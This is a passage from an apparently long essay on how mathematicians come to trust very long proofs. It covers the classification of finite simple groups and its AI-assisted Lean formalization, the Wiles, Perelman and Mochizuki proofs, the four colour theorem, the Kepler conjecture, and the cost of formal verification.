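Habgood-Coote and Tanswell compare this to the way people know that their country hasn't gone to war, which is that they would have heard. The inference is sound only if somebody is looking for the thing in question, is able to find it and would report it. A group theorist who found a new sporadic group would certainly have published it. One who found an error in an old paper would more likely have written to the author to ask whether it mattered, and journals do not systematically publish such errors. The lack of reports was therefore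 better evidence that the list was complete than that the proof was. Not everyone trusted this evidence even for the list. When a colleague asked Thompson whether he could find a missing group if his admission to heaven depended on it, he said he would have no chance.

### Rewriting the proof before its authors die

By the early 1980s Gorenstein had begun a second-generation proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. They wanted to correct the local errors, simplify old arguments using later ideas and make clear how the parts fitted together.

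Lyons and Solomon (2019) outline the proof in *Update on GLS*. They again take the smallest simple group missing from the list, and choose a prime number to guide the analysis, using 2 if the group is odd and an odd prime if it is even. In the main case, they examine the centralizers of elements of that prime order and look for pieces built from known simple groups. They move from one element to others that commute with it until the pieces stop growing. They then show that a few neighbouring pieces generate a known simple group and that this is the entire group, which contradicts the assumption that it was missing from the list. Eight volumes had appeared by 2018, and together they imply that the smallest missing group, if there is one, must be even. Four more were in progress in 2019, with Inna Capdeboscq, Gernot Stroth and others as collaborators. For the quasithin case, the project cites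 Aschbacher and Smith.

The second-generation proof has taken much longer than its authors hoped. Ronan gives 2010 as the target date for completion. The three authors' 1994 estimate was 3,000 to 4,000 pages. By November 2024 the total was about 5,000, and Wu (2024) described the final volumes as near completion in *The state of finite simple groups*, a discussion among Lean users. Other group theorists are working on different approaches. Solomon hopes these will eventually provide two substantially different proofs of most of the classification, though Feit and Thompson's theorem would still have only one proof.

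Gorenstein died in 1992. Smith explained the urgency in 2015, saying, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Steingart calls this kind of loss "uninvention", a word sociologists had used for the possible loss of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons. Printed papers preserve the steps of an argument but omit much of what a reader needs, including some theorems so familiar to the specialists that nobody wrote them down. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that the proof still seemed to depend on papers citing other papers that never appeared. Ronan says that following the published arguments took years of study, partly because their authors wrote in haste.

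The verification lag here is worse than a simple backlog because the number of people able to check the proof is falling. In a simple backlog, the number of checks per year stays constant, so the experts would eventually catch up if new work stopped arriving. One estimate from 2005 put the number of people with a good overview of the proof at about a dozen. If one of them stopped work every three years and nobody took their place, none would be left after 36 years, however little remained to be checked. Whether an error counts as local also depends on these people, because an error that a specialist could have repaired in an afternoon in 1985 may require original research once the specialists have gone.

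### Can a group know what no member has checked?

No one has read the whole proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell ask in what sense anybody knows the classification, and they distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Someone can know that a theorem is true because a reliable person told them. They can know its proof, meaning they understand the argument and can carry it out. Or they can know the theorem because they worked through the proof themselves. Any mathematician may know the classification by testimony. Even Gorenstein didn't know it in either of the other two ways, because he couldn't follow some of the papers and wasn't sure how many there were.

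They answer that the community knows the proof cumulatively, in the way that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. The programmer knows how to write the software, the chemist knows how to make the fuel, and their knowledge combines. On this view, group theorists collectively knew the proof in 2004 if each contributor understood their own part and some people understood how the parts fitted together.

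Philosophers have proposed that an expert must be able to survey a proof and be convinced by its steps alone, and that it must be possible to trace any counterexample to a faulty step. No individual can do this for the classification. One can therefore drop these conditions, apply them to communities instead of individuals, or deny that anyone has proved the theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell favour applying them to communities, but grant that Buzzard's scepticism was justified.

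The weak point is knowing how the parts fit together. Suppose one author proves a theorem about groups with some property, and another applies it to groups that lack the property. Both may understand their own papers perfectly, but the combined proof is invalid, and reading each paper separately would not reveal the problem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell accept that an incorrect proof can't support knowledge, so their account makes the community's knowledge depend on the proof being correct, which no member was in a position to confirm.

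### What formalization found

In the 2024 discussion that Wu started, Buzzard said that the proof was too long for people to formalize, but that AI might soon do a decent job. 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that FormaTheoria, a system from a team at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, had formalized four of the theorems involved between January and August 2026, in more than 994,000 lines. A team member said that the full classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks after that report, on 26 October, the AI mathematics company Axiom released a complete formal proof. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the first-generation proof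 and draws on 715 papers and books.

Most of the mistakes found were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 more serious departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The worst concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A group G is unbalanced if it has an involution t whose centralizer C satisfies O(C) ⊄ O(G), where O(X) is the largest normal subgroup of X with an odd number of elements. The theorem lists the possible exceptions of this kind, and the classification needs it to show that nothing is missing.

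The 1986 proof was by Walter, whose earlier paper neither Gorenstein nor the referee could get through. It relied on a false assertion, and one counterexample is a group of 2 × 2 matrices with only 58,800 elements. Axiom repaired the argument with help from Lyons and Solomon, who had both been part of the original classification effort. The repair used a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work, so the error does not look local in the sense of being fixable by experts without substantial new mathematics. The classification proof therefore still had a gap after 2004, and the gap went unnoticed for 40 years.

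The experts of 1980 were twice right about the theorem but wrong about the state of its proof. These two cases show that a central step in a famous proof can be wrong for decades while hundreds of people rely on the result, but not that experts are generally right to expect repairs to succeed. If such expectations failed half the time, two independent ones would still both be correct a quarter of the time, and these two are not independent because they concern the same theorem. The rate of one serious problem per 440 pages is also specific to this literature, whose authors were writing up unusually long arguments in a hurry.

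A machine check removes the need to trust the people who wrote the proof, but somebody still has to read the statement. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard estimates that the definitions behind Axiom's statement take up about 5,600 lines. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the statement would be false and the kernel would have rejected any proof. But a definition that accidentally admitted too much would make the theorem easier to prove. Checking for that error means proving facts about the groups on the list. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) does this for fifteen of the sporadic groups, using its own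 constructions.

Other projects are already building on Axiom's work. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, connected it to a second library to formalize a conjecture about the Monster. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Someone with the right expertise has to judge those definitions, and judge them again when the library changes. Guu concludes that everyone else has to trust the maintainers and the expert community, much as mathematicians who used the classification in the 1980s had to trust the group theorists.

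## Long proofs by single authors: Wiles, Perelman and Mochizuki

The group theorists behind the classification each knew part of its proof from the start, but when one person writes a long proof alone, everyone else has to learn it from that person. Andrew Wiles, Grigori Perelman and Shinichi Mochizuki each announced such a proof of a famous conjecture. Experts accepted Wiles's proof within two years and Perelman's within four. They still disagree about Mochizuki's, which he posted in 2012.

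### Wiles: a gap that the author conceded

Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. Gerhard Frey had noticed that if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p ≥ 5, the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would define a strange elliptic curve. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that this curve could not be modular, which means roughly that no single, highly symmetric function could encode how many solutions its equation has modulo each prime. Wiles claimed to have proved that all elliptic curves in a large class, including any curve of Frey's type, are modular. If he was right, Frey's curve cannot exist, so Fermat's equation has no solution for any such p.

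The journal's editor divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Nicholas Katz took the third chapter and spent July and August going through it line by line, emailing Wiles a question once or twice a day. Wiles could answer most of them quickly, but one, about a step that limits the size of an object called a Selmer group, exposed a gap. Wiles acknowledged the gap publicly in December and worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had given up years earlier would work instead. The repaired proof came out in May 1995.

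Katz had seen the faulty argument before. Early in 1993 Wiles had confided in him and given a graduate lecture course so that Katz could check the calculations. The students stopped coming, but Katz stayed to the end and still didn't notice the gap. He found it only when he had to account for every line, which is more than most referees attempt.

The gap was also well defined. Wiles and Katz agreed on what the step had to prove and that the manuscript did not prove it. Most of the other chapters were unaffected. Any expert in the field could have tried to prove the missing bound.

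### Perelman: a terse proof that others wrote out

The Poincaré conjecture states that if a three-dimensional space is finite and has no edge, and every loop in it can be shrunk to a point, then the space can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman posted his proof in three preprints between November 2002 and July 2003. They totaled fewer than 70 pages, and he never submitted them to a journal.

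Perelman used the Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982. It gradually changes the shape of a space according to its curvature, somewhat as heat evens out the temperature of a metal bar. Hamilton hoped to turn any space of the right kind into a round sphere this way, but the flow can pinch a space into thin necks, where the curvature becomes infinite. Perelman worked out what these places look like and showed how to cut them out and restart the flow. An early result in the first preprint ruled out one kind of collapse that had blocked Hamilton's programme. It took only a few pages, so specialists could check it soon after the preprint appeared, and it would have been valuable even if the rest of the proof had failed.

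Perelman lectured in the United States in April 2003 and answered questions. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote out the details: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. All three accounts appeared in 2006, and Morgan and Tian's was about seven times as long as the preprints. Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be corrected with Perelman's own methods. By then Perelman had resigned his post and withdrawn from mathematics, but the others no longer needed his help.

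### What Mochizuki set out to prove

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. For 1 + 8 = 9, they are only 2 and 3, so d is 6, which is less than 9. As stated in O'Neil's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε).

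The most extreme known triple is 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. The second number is 3¹⁰ × 109 and the third is 23⁵, so d is 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042, and c is about d^1.63. The ε is necessary because 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives a triple with c > d for every n.

A proof of the abc conjecture would have large consequences. For example, it would imply that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has only finitely many solutions in positive whole numbers with no common factor, counting all exponents n ≥ 4 together. The distinct primes that divide aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ are the ones that divide a, b and c, so their product is less than c³. Since cⁿ is at least c⁴, which is larger than (c³)^1.3, every solution is an exception to the abc inequality with ε = 0.3. If the conjecture is true, there are only finitely many such exceptions.

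Mochizuki's proof uses his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The four papers take up 719 journal pages and rely on another two decades of his work. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of what the theory attempts. Raising numbers to the Nth power preserves multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is true, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is false. In the simplified picture, two copies of a number system are glued together by matching each number x in one copy to xᴺ in the other. Multiplication then agrees across the two copies, but addition doesn't. Mochizuki looks for a procedure that starts from what the copies share and reconstructs the addition of both, up to a limited error.

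Such a procedure would give an upper bound on a number's height h, which is his term for its logarithm. Taking the Nth power of the number multiplies its height by N. If the reconstruction shows that this changes the height by at most C, then Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1).

Mochizuki concedes that this looks hopeless for ordinary whole numbers. The full theory works with the heights of elliptic curves and draws on anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a number system or a curve one can recover from its symmetries. A triple a + b = c gives an elliptic curve of the same type as Frey's, and a suitable bound on the curve's height limits c in terms of d.

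### The disputed corollary

Theorem 3.11, in the third paper, describes the reconstruction. Corollary 3.12 uses it to compare the volumes of two objects, the Θ-pilot and the q-pilot, which play the roles of the Nth power and the original number. Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture depends on the inequality in this corollary.

For years outsiders could neither confirm nor refute this step. *Easy as ABC* (2022) reports that workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not lead to acceptance. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), in December 2017 Brian Conrad observed that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for the proof, and Frank Calegari wrote that mathematicians hesitated to call it wrong because they could not point to a definite error.

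Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, went to Kyoto the following March. Mochizuki (2019) reports that they talked with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi for about 25 hours over five days. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix (2018) concluded that there was no proof and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy.

Their objection concerns the many copies of the real number line on which the theory measures volumes. To compare volumes on different copies, someone has to say how a unit on one translates into a unit on another. Scholze and Stix identified all the copies consistently. In the simplified picture, this puts h and Nh on the same line, where they differ by (N − 1)h. The error C then has to be at least (N − 1)h, or else Nh ≤ h + C would be false. But with an error that large the inequality says only that Nh is at most Nh, and it puts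 no limit on h. (The actual scaling factors are a series of squares instead of a single N, but the difficulty is the same.)

James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, offers an analogy in the comments on Woit (2025), *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. A programmer writes a line with a syntax error and runs its left side on one computer and its right side on another, so neither machine reports the error. In this analogy, Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer.

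Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects that must be kept distinct as if they were the same. In *Comments on the Manuscript*, he argued that a simplification can be harmless for one purpose and hide the essential idea for another, and he said he had never agreed that theirs was harmless. His longer reply of 2021, *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, compares the mistake to confusing a line segment with a loop. The segment's two endpoints look exactly alike, but treating them as the same point turns the segment into a loop.

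In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Mochizuki also complains that Scholze and Stix never proved that their simplified theory stands in any logical relation to his, and only expressed confidence that restoring the details would make no difference. The complaint is logically fair, because a contradiction in a simplified theory refutes the original only if the simplification has left out nothing that matters. But the burden of proof is on the person who claims the theorem. If the distinction between the copies makes the inequality informative, Mochizuki should be able to show the line where it does so, and after a week with him Scholze and Stix were not convinced that there was one.

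### Publication, and a third position

In April 2020 the Kyoto institute where Mochizuki works announced that its journal would publish the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but did not take part in the decision. Peter Woit's post *Latest on abc* quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment had not changed. It also quotes the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. Woit heard that the editors knew about the objection and went ahead without any plan to release the arguments that had persuaded them (*Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*). After the papers came out in 2021, Scholze reviewed them for a mathematical database. The forum thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths* quotes his verdict that the argument for Corollary 3.12 "is not a proof".

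Mochizuki's proof passed peer review, but few outsiders changed their minds. Referees normally need to convince only an editor, because readers can follow the paper and judge for themselves. Here readers couldn't follow the paper, so they needed the referees' reasons. Mochizuki treats the publication as settling the matter and says that mathematicians have verified the theory countless times.

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, claims that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that every mathematical assertion in Scholze and Stix's manuscript is false, and that his own papers complete the proof. In his view, Mochizuki needs many truly different versions of the arithmetic of one number system but never proves that they exist. Joshi (2025), in *FAQ about the proof of the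 abc-conjecture*, finds these versions in number systems that exist for each prime p and have identical addition and multiplication but differ in which numbers lie close together. He argues that if the theory uses these, nobody can treat the versions as the same without losing something, and Scholze and Stix's simplification fails.

Joshi has persuaded neither camp. Mochizuki compares Joshi's preprints to the hallucinations of a chatbot. According to Woit, Scholze also disagrees with Joshi. Woit adds that the experts he asked were all pessimistic and that he hopes a reputable journal will find referees for the papers. Joshi complained in his 2024 *Report on Scholze-Stix-Mochizuki Controversy* that many specialists had distanced themselves from the conversation. Their reluctance is understandable, since a referee would have to learn a second new theory to judge whether it repairs the first.

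### What a proof assistant could settle

Mochizuki and some of the outsiders are now turning to Lean. Mochizuki plans to formalize IUT in five stages, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and in April 2026 he was early in the first stage. His group had split that step in two by inserting an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the published papers. They had written skeletal Lean code for the second half, from 3.11.5 to the corollary, but he judged it not ready for release. He values Lean mainly as a means of communication. He says that the logic of the theory is simple and that the code records it in a form critics cannot misread.

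Even a complete version of that code would leave room for doubt, because "Theorem 3.11.5" may already contain the comparison that Scholze and Stix reject. In that case, the code would prove only that the comparison implies the corollary, and the dispute would be over whether Theorem 3.11 implies 3.11.5. Mochizuki reports progress on formalizing that implication too.

The other effort is LANA, short for "Lean for anabelian geometry", which ZEN Mathematics Center (2026) announced on 31 March after working on it privately since 2023. Fumiharu Kato leads the team, whose other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, and the Lean experts Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had earlier led the formalization of a difficult proof by Scholze, at Scholze's request. The team has begun contributing the foundations of anabelian geometry to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They discussed IUT for more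 than a year before they could say precisely where they were stuck.

The LANA team, which is trying to verify Mochizuki's IUT theory in Lean, got stuck between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz says that the team had approached the point from several directions and could now state it precisely enough for Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory to the others, says that many of them still felt there was an insurmountable wall. The interim report of July 2026, summarized in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), finds that Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the q-pilot's volume must be equivalent, or how to match one of the reconstruction's several possible outputs with the data that the input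 determines. The project suspended judgment on whether the gap is in the proof or in its members' understanding.

Kedlaya thinks the contradiction Scholze and Stix believed they had found came from a miscommunication, and he considers the status of IUT unresolved. If he is right, the best-known refutation fails. But a sympathetic team, guided by an expert from Kyoto, still could not get through the step that Scholze and Stix singled out. That failure seems to me to count more against the proof than the 2018 manuscript did, because nobody can blame it on a week of hurried conversation.

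A finished Lean proof of the abc conjecture would end the main dispute, as Timothy Chow argues in a comment on Woit's post. The conjecture is short, so anyone can check that the formal statement is the right one, and nobody has to agree about copies and labels inside the proof. (Conceptual arguments about AI safety rarely end in a statement that everyone can read the same way.) A failed attempt to formalize the proof would settle much less, because Mochizuki could always say that the formalizers were incompetent or that Lean was inadequate. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture would rule that out, and hardly anyone expects the conjecture to be false.

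Two intermediate outcomes are possible. LANA might show that Corollary 3.12 is false under LANA's formal definitions, but Mochizuki could answer that those definitions are wrong. No version of the corollary exists that both sides accept. Alternatively, a person or an AI system might prove the abc conjecture by an unrelated route, which would settle the conjecture without showing whether IUT proves it.

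Fermat's last theorem was much easier to formalize in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote the complete formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. But according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the formal proof follows a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor rather than Wiles's papers, so human experts had already done much of the work of making the proof easier to follow. Mochizuki thinks that automatic formalization may eventually handle the later stages of his plan, but he expects the first two stages to need his own group.

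### What experts need in order to agree

Length explains only part of the difference between the three cases. Mochizuki's papers are much longer than Wiles's or Perelman's, but readers finished Morgan and Tian's account of Perelman's proof, which is nearly 500 pages long.

Familiarity mattered more, because Wiles and Perelman added new ideas to methods that other specialists already used, so a reader could begin at the new part. A reader of IUT first has to learn Mochizuki's own vocabulary and much of his earlier work. Mochizuki himself says that nobody will study the theory seriously without some confidence that it is correct, which they can gain only by studying it. Perelman's readers avoided a similar problem because his first preprint contained a short result that they could check and use straight away, which gave them a reason to spend three years on the rest. Outsiders have had no comparable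 result from IUT, although Boyd reports that some anabelian geometers hope to extract useful techniques from it that do not depend on the abc proof.

All three authors answered questions, but with different results. Wiles's answers either satisfied Katz or exposed the gap. After Perelman's lectures, his readers could continue without him. Mochizuki declined invitations to lecture abroad, but he received Scholze and Stix for a week and says that they have since refused his offers of further discussion. But his explanations have rarely enabled an outsider to explain the argument to someone else. O'Neil insisted in November 2012 that convincing other mathematicians was Mochizuki's responsibility. Her standard is reasonable for deciding when to call something a theorem, though it doesn't establish whether the conjecture is true or the proof is correct.

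Three teams with no obligation to Perelman were also willing to spend years on his proof. IUT had no similar effort until LANA began, more than a decade after the papers appeared. Even willing experts need to agree on what a disputed step means before they can settle whether it is right. Katz and Wiles agreed on this from the outset, whereas LANA has spent much of its time trying to reach such an agreement.

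Three famous proofs are a poor guide to how such disputes usually go. A mathematician commenting as "DL" on Woit's post recalls pointing out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. Typically the author resisted for a couple of days, agreed there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to repair it and then withdrew the claim. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it suggests that Wiles's response was normal and that deadlock is rare.

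The conditions that lead experts to agree on a proof do not guarantee that it is correct. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. One was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundation of a new field, motivic cohomology. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. Around 2000, he was lecturing on it, with Pierre Deligne checking every step, when he discovered that a key lemma was false as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments known to be correct.

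The other error was in a paper Voevodsky published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to its main theorem but could not say which step of the proof was wrong, so readers had no easy way to tell whether the mistake was in the proof or the counterexample. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. By then he had spent years developing new foundations for mathematics that would let him check his proofs with a computer.

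## Computer-assisted proofs and the cost of formal verification

Voevodsky wanted a computer to check proofs that people had written. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used one to carry out part of their proof of the four colour theorem, and other mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a calculation they could not repeat by hand. That proof and a similar proof of the Kepler conjecture later led to two of the first large formal proofs. Both formalizations took experts years, while in 2026 AI systems formalized much longer arguments in weeks.

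### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours.) Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Shrinking that country away leaves a smaller map, for which four colours suffice. When the country is put back, the fourth colour is free if its neighbours use only three. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, the next step is to trace every path from the red neighbour that crosses only red and green countries. If no path reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along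 all of them turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If some path does reach it, that path separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue-yellow swap starting at the blue neighbour frees blue without affecting the yellow neighbour.

When a country's five neighbours use all four colours, one colour appears twice, and Kempe made two colour swaps to remove both appearances. Each swap works alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which the first swap breaks the barrier that the second one needs. Kempe admitted the mistake and could not repair it. His paper was short and elementary enough for readers to follow all of it, yet they missed the flaw for eleven years.

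Appel and Haken still followed Kempe's plan. Kempe had listed four local patterns (a country with two, three, four or five neighbours), at least one of which appears in every map. Mathematicians call such a list an unavoidable set. He then tried to show that each pattern is reducible, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain it. If every pattern in an unavoidable set is reducible, no map needs five colours. Kempe's argument failed only for the country with five neighbours, and Appel and Haken replaced that pattern with 1,834 larger ones.

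Appel and Haken found their unavoidable set by assigning numerical charges to the countries on a map and moving the charges around. In a map where exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the surrounding sea as a country, they gave each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12, so some country has a positive charge and therefore at most five neighbours. They then wrote more than 300 rules for moving charge between nearby countries. The total stays at 12, so some country still ends up with a positive charge, and they showed by hand that its surroundings must contain one of the patterns in their set.

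The computer had to prove each pattern reducible, which roughly means showing that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the pattern, if necessary after colour swaps like Kempe's. To do this, it checked the colourings of the ring of countries around the pattern. A ring of 14 countries, the largest they allowed, has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only by renaming the colours are counted as one. The work took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

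The best-known error in Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem was in the part done by hand, although many sceptics had worried about the computer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of the hand-done part for a thesis in 1981 and found a mistake in the rules for moving charge. Appel and Haken corrected it, along with several mistakes that other readers had found, in a book they published in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later tried to verify the proof but gave up, because they found it easier to write their own along the same lines. Their proof, published in 1997, used 633 patterns and 32 rules, and a computer could check both parts.

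Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, with help from Benjamin Werner, turned this simpler version into a formal proof in 2005. He wrote the colouring programs in the proof assistant Coq and proved them correct there, so nobody had to trust the original programs. The result was about 60,000 lines long.

### Must a person be able to survey a proof?

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's work on the four-color theorem as a proof meant changing the concept of proof. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read through all of it. Nobody can do this for the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believe them because computers are reliable, which is an empirical matter, so he concluded that the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment. He told a fable about Simon, a Martian mathematician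 so brilliant that his colleagues accept results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and eventually treat "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he regarded both as appeals to authority.

Two replies appeared the following year. Paul Teller answered that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't affect whether it is a proof, and that computers extend people's ability to check, as pencil and paper did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that the empirical element was not new, since anyone who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes.

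The replies seem right about reliability. Readers could survey Kempe's proof, and it was wrong. The mistake Schmidt found in Appel and Haken's proof was in the hand-checked half, which readers could also survey in principle. Still, because Kempe's argument could be surveyed, Heawood could explain exactly why it failed, and Appel and Haken could reuse most of it.

Formal proof solves half of the problem in the fable. If Simon had to write his proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light, his colleagues would need to trust only its kernel and their own reading of what he claimed to have proved. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) puts the kernel at a few hundred lines of code. His colleagues would know that Simon was right but might still have no idea why.

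### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, which is the share filled by a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. More exactly, for any set V of centres of non-overlapping balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V. The second term allows for balls near the edge and shrinks relative to the first as r grows.

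A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof first has to make the problem finite. It does this by dividing space into cells that depend on the packing, which reduces the conjecture to questions about one ball and its close neighbours. In the version that Hales later formalized, a neighbour whose centre is at distance t from the centre of the central ball, with t between 2 and 2.52, counts for (2.52 − t)/0.52. This value falls from 1 for a neighbour that touches the central ball to 0 for one at distance 2.52. The proof must show that the total never exceeds 12. This bound implies the older theorem that at most twelve equal balls can touch another of the same size, because thirteen touching balls would count for 13. The proof only needs to consider up to 15 neighbours at a time.

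If some cluster of neighbours exceeded 12, its layout would correspond to a network of points and lines that meets a long list of conditions. A computer can list all such networks. The original list had over 5,000 and the final one had 18,762. For each network, the distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy a system of inequalities, and the proof shows that no solution exists. Most of the inequalities are nonlinear, so the proof replaces the nonlinear quantities with new variables. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. When y replaces x², the conditions become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which contradict each other even if we ignore how y depends on x. The full proof needs 43,078 calculations of this type.

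It also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron. The computer proves these with interval arithmetic, which works with guaranteed upper and lower limits instead of rounded numbers. Suppose, for example, that it has to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. The simplest method gives limits of −0.11 and 1.22, which don't rule out a negative value. A method that also uses the function's rate of change gives 0.108 and 0.927, so the function must be positive. Where the limits are still too loose, the computer divides the region into smaller boxes and tries again.

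The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2003 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. In his account of the review, Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that the referees had checked many specific assertions in detail and found each essentially correct. Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that they had become exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission.

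The published proof nevertheless contained a significant error in a step called the main estimate. Hales and several colleagues corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The referees were right about the theorem but had missed a mistake in the hardest part of the text, which is unsurprising if they checked only some of its assertions.

Hales had by then decided to bypass referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, and groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in August 2014. He estimates that the project took 20 work-years. The formal proof has about half a million lines, and checking the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second group, in Nijmegen, reran that calculation and got the same results.

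Hales spent most of his own time rewriting the mathematics. As he made the 1998 text precise enough to formalize, it grew towards 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a better way to divide space, which moved much of the difficulty from the text into the computer calculations and shortened the written proof to about 300 pages. Hales and colleagues therefore say that they have verified the theorem by a related route, but not the original proof or its code. They formalized the list of networks in Isabelle and everything else in HOL Light, and they consider the statement they translated by hand between the two to be the part most exposed to error.

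### What formalization cost by hand

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the expert effort behind the classic formal proofs to writing specifications, building libraries, and engineering and maintaining the proofs. Building libraries took much of the time in the early projects because, as *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) explains, a new theorem can be formalized only after everything it depends on, starting from elementary arithmetic.

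After formalizing the four colour theorem, Gonthier led a team of about 15 people who did the same for Feit and Thompson's odd order theorem, a major part of the classification of finite simple groups. From 2006 to 2012 they wrote about 150,000 lines of code, following two later books that had tidied up the 255-page original proof. Much of the code was general algebra that other projects could reuse. Flyspeck's contributors, by contrast, mostly proved each lemma in the narrowest form that would do, which Hales somewhat regrets.

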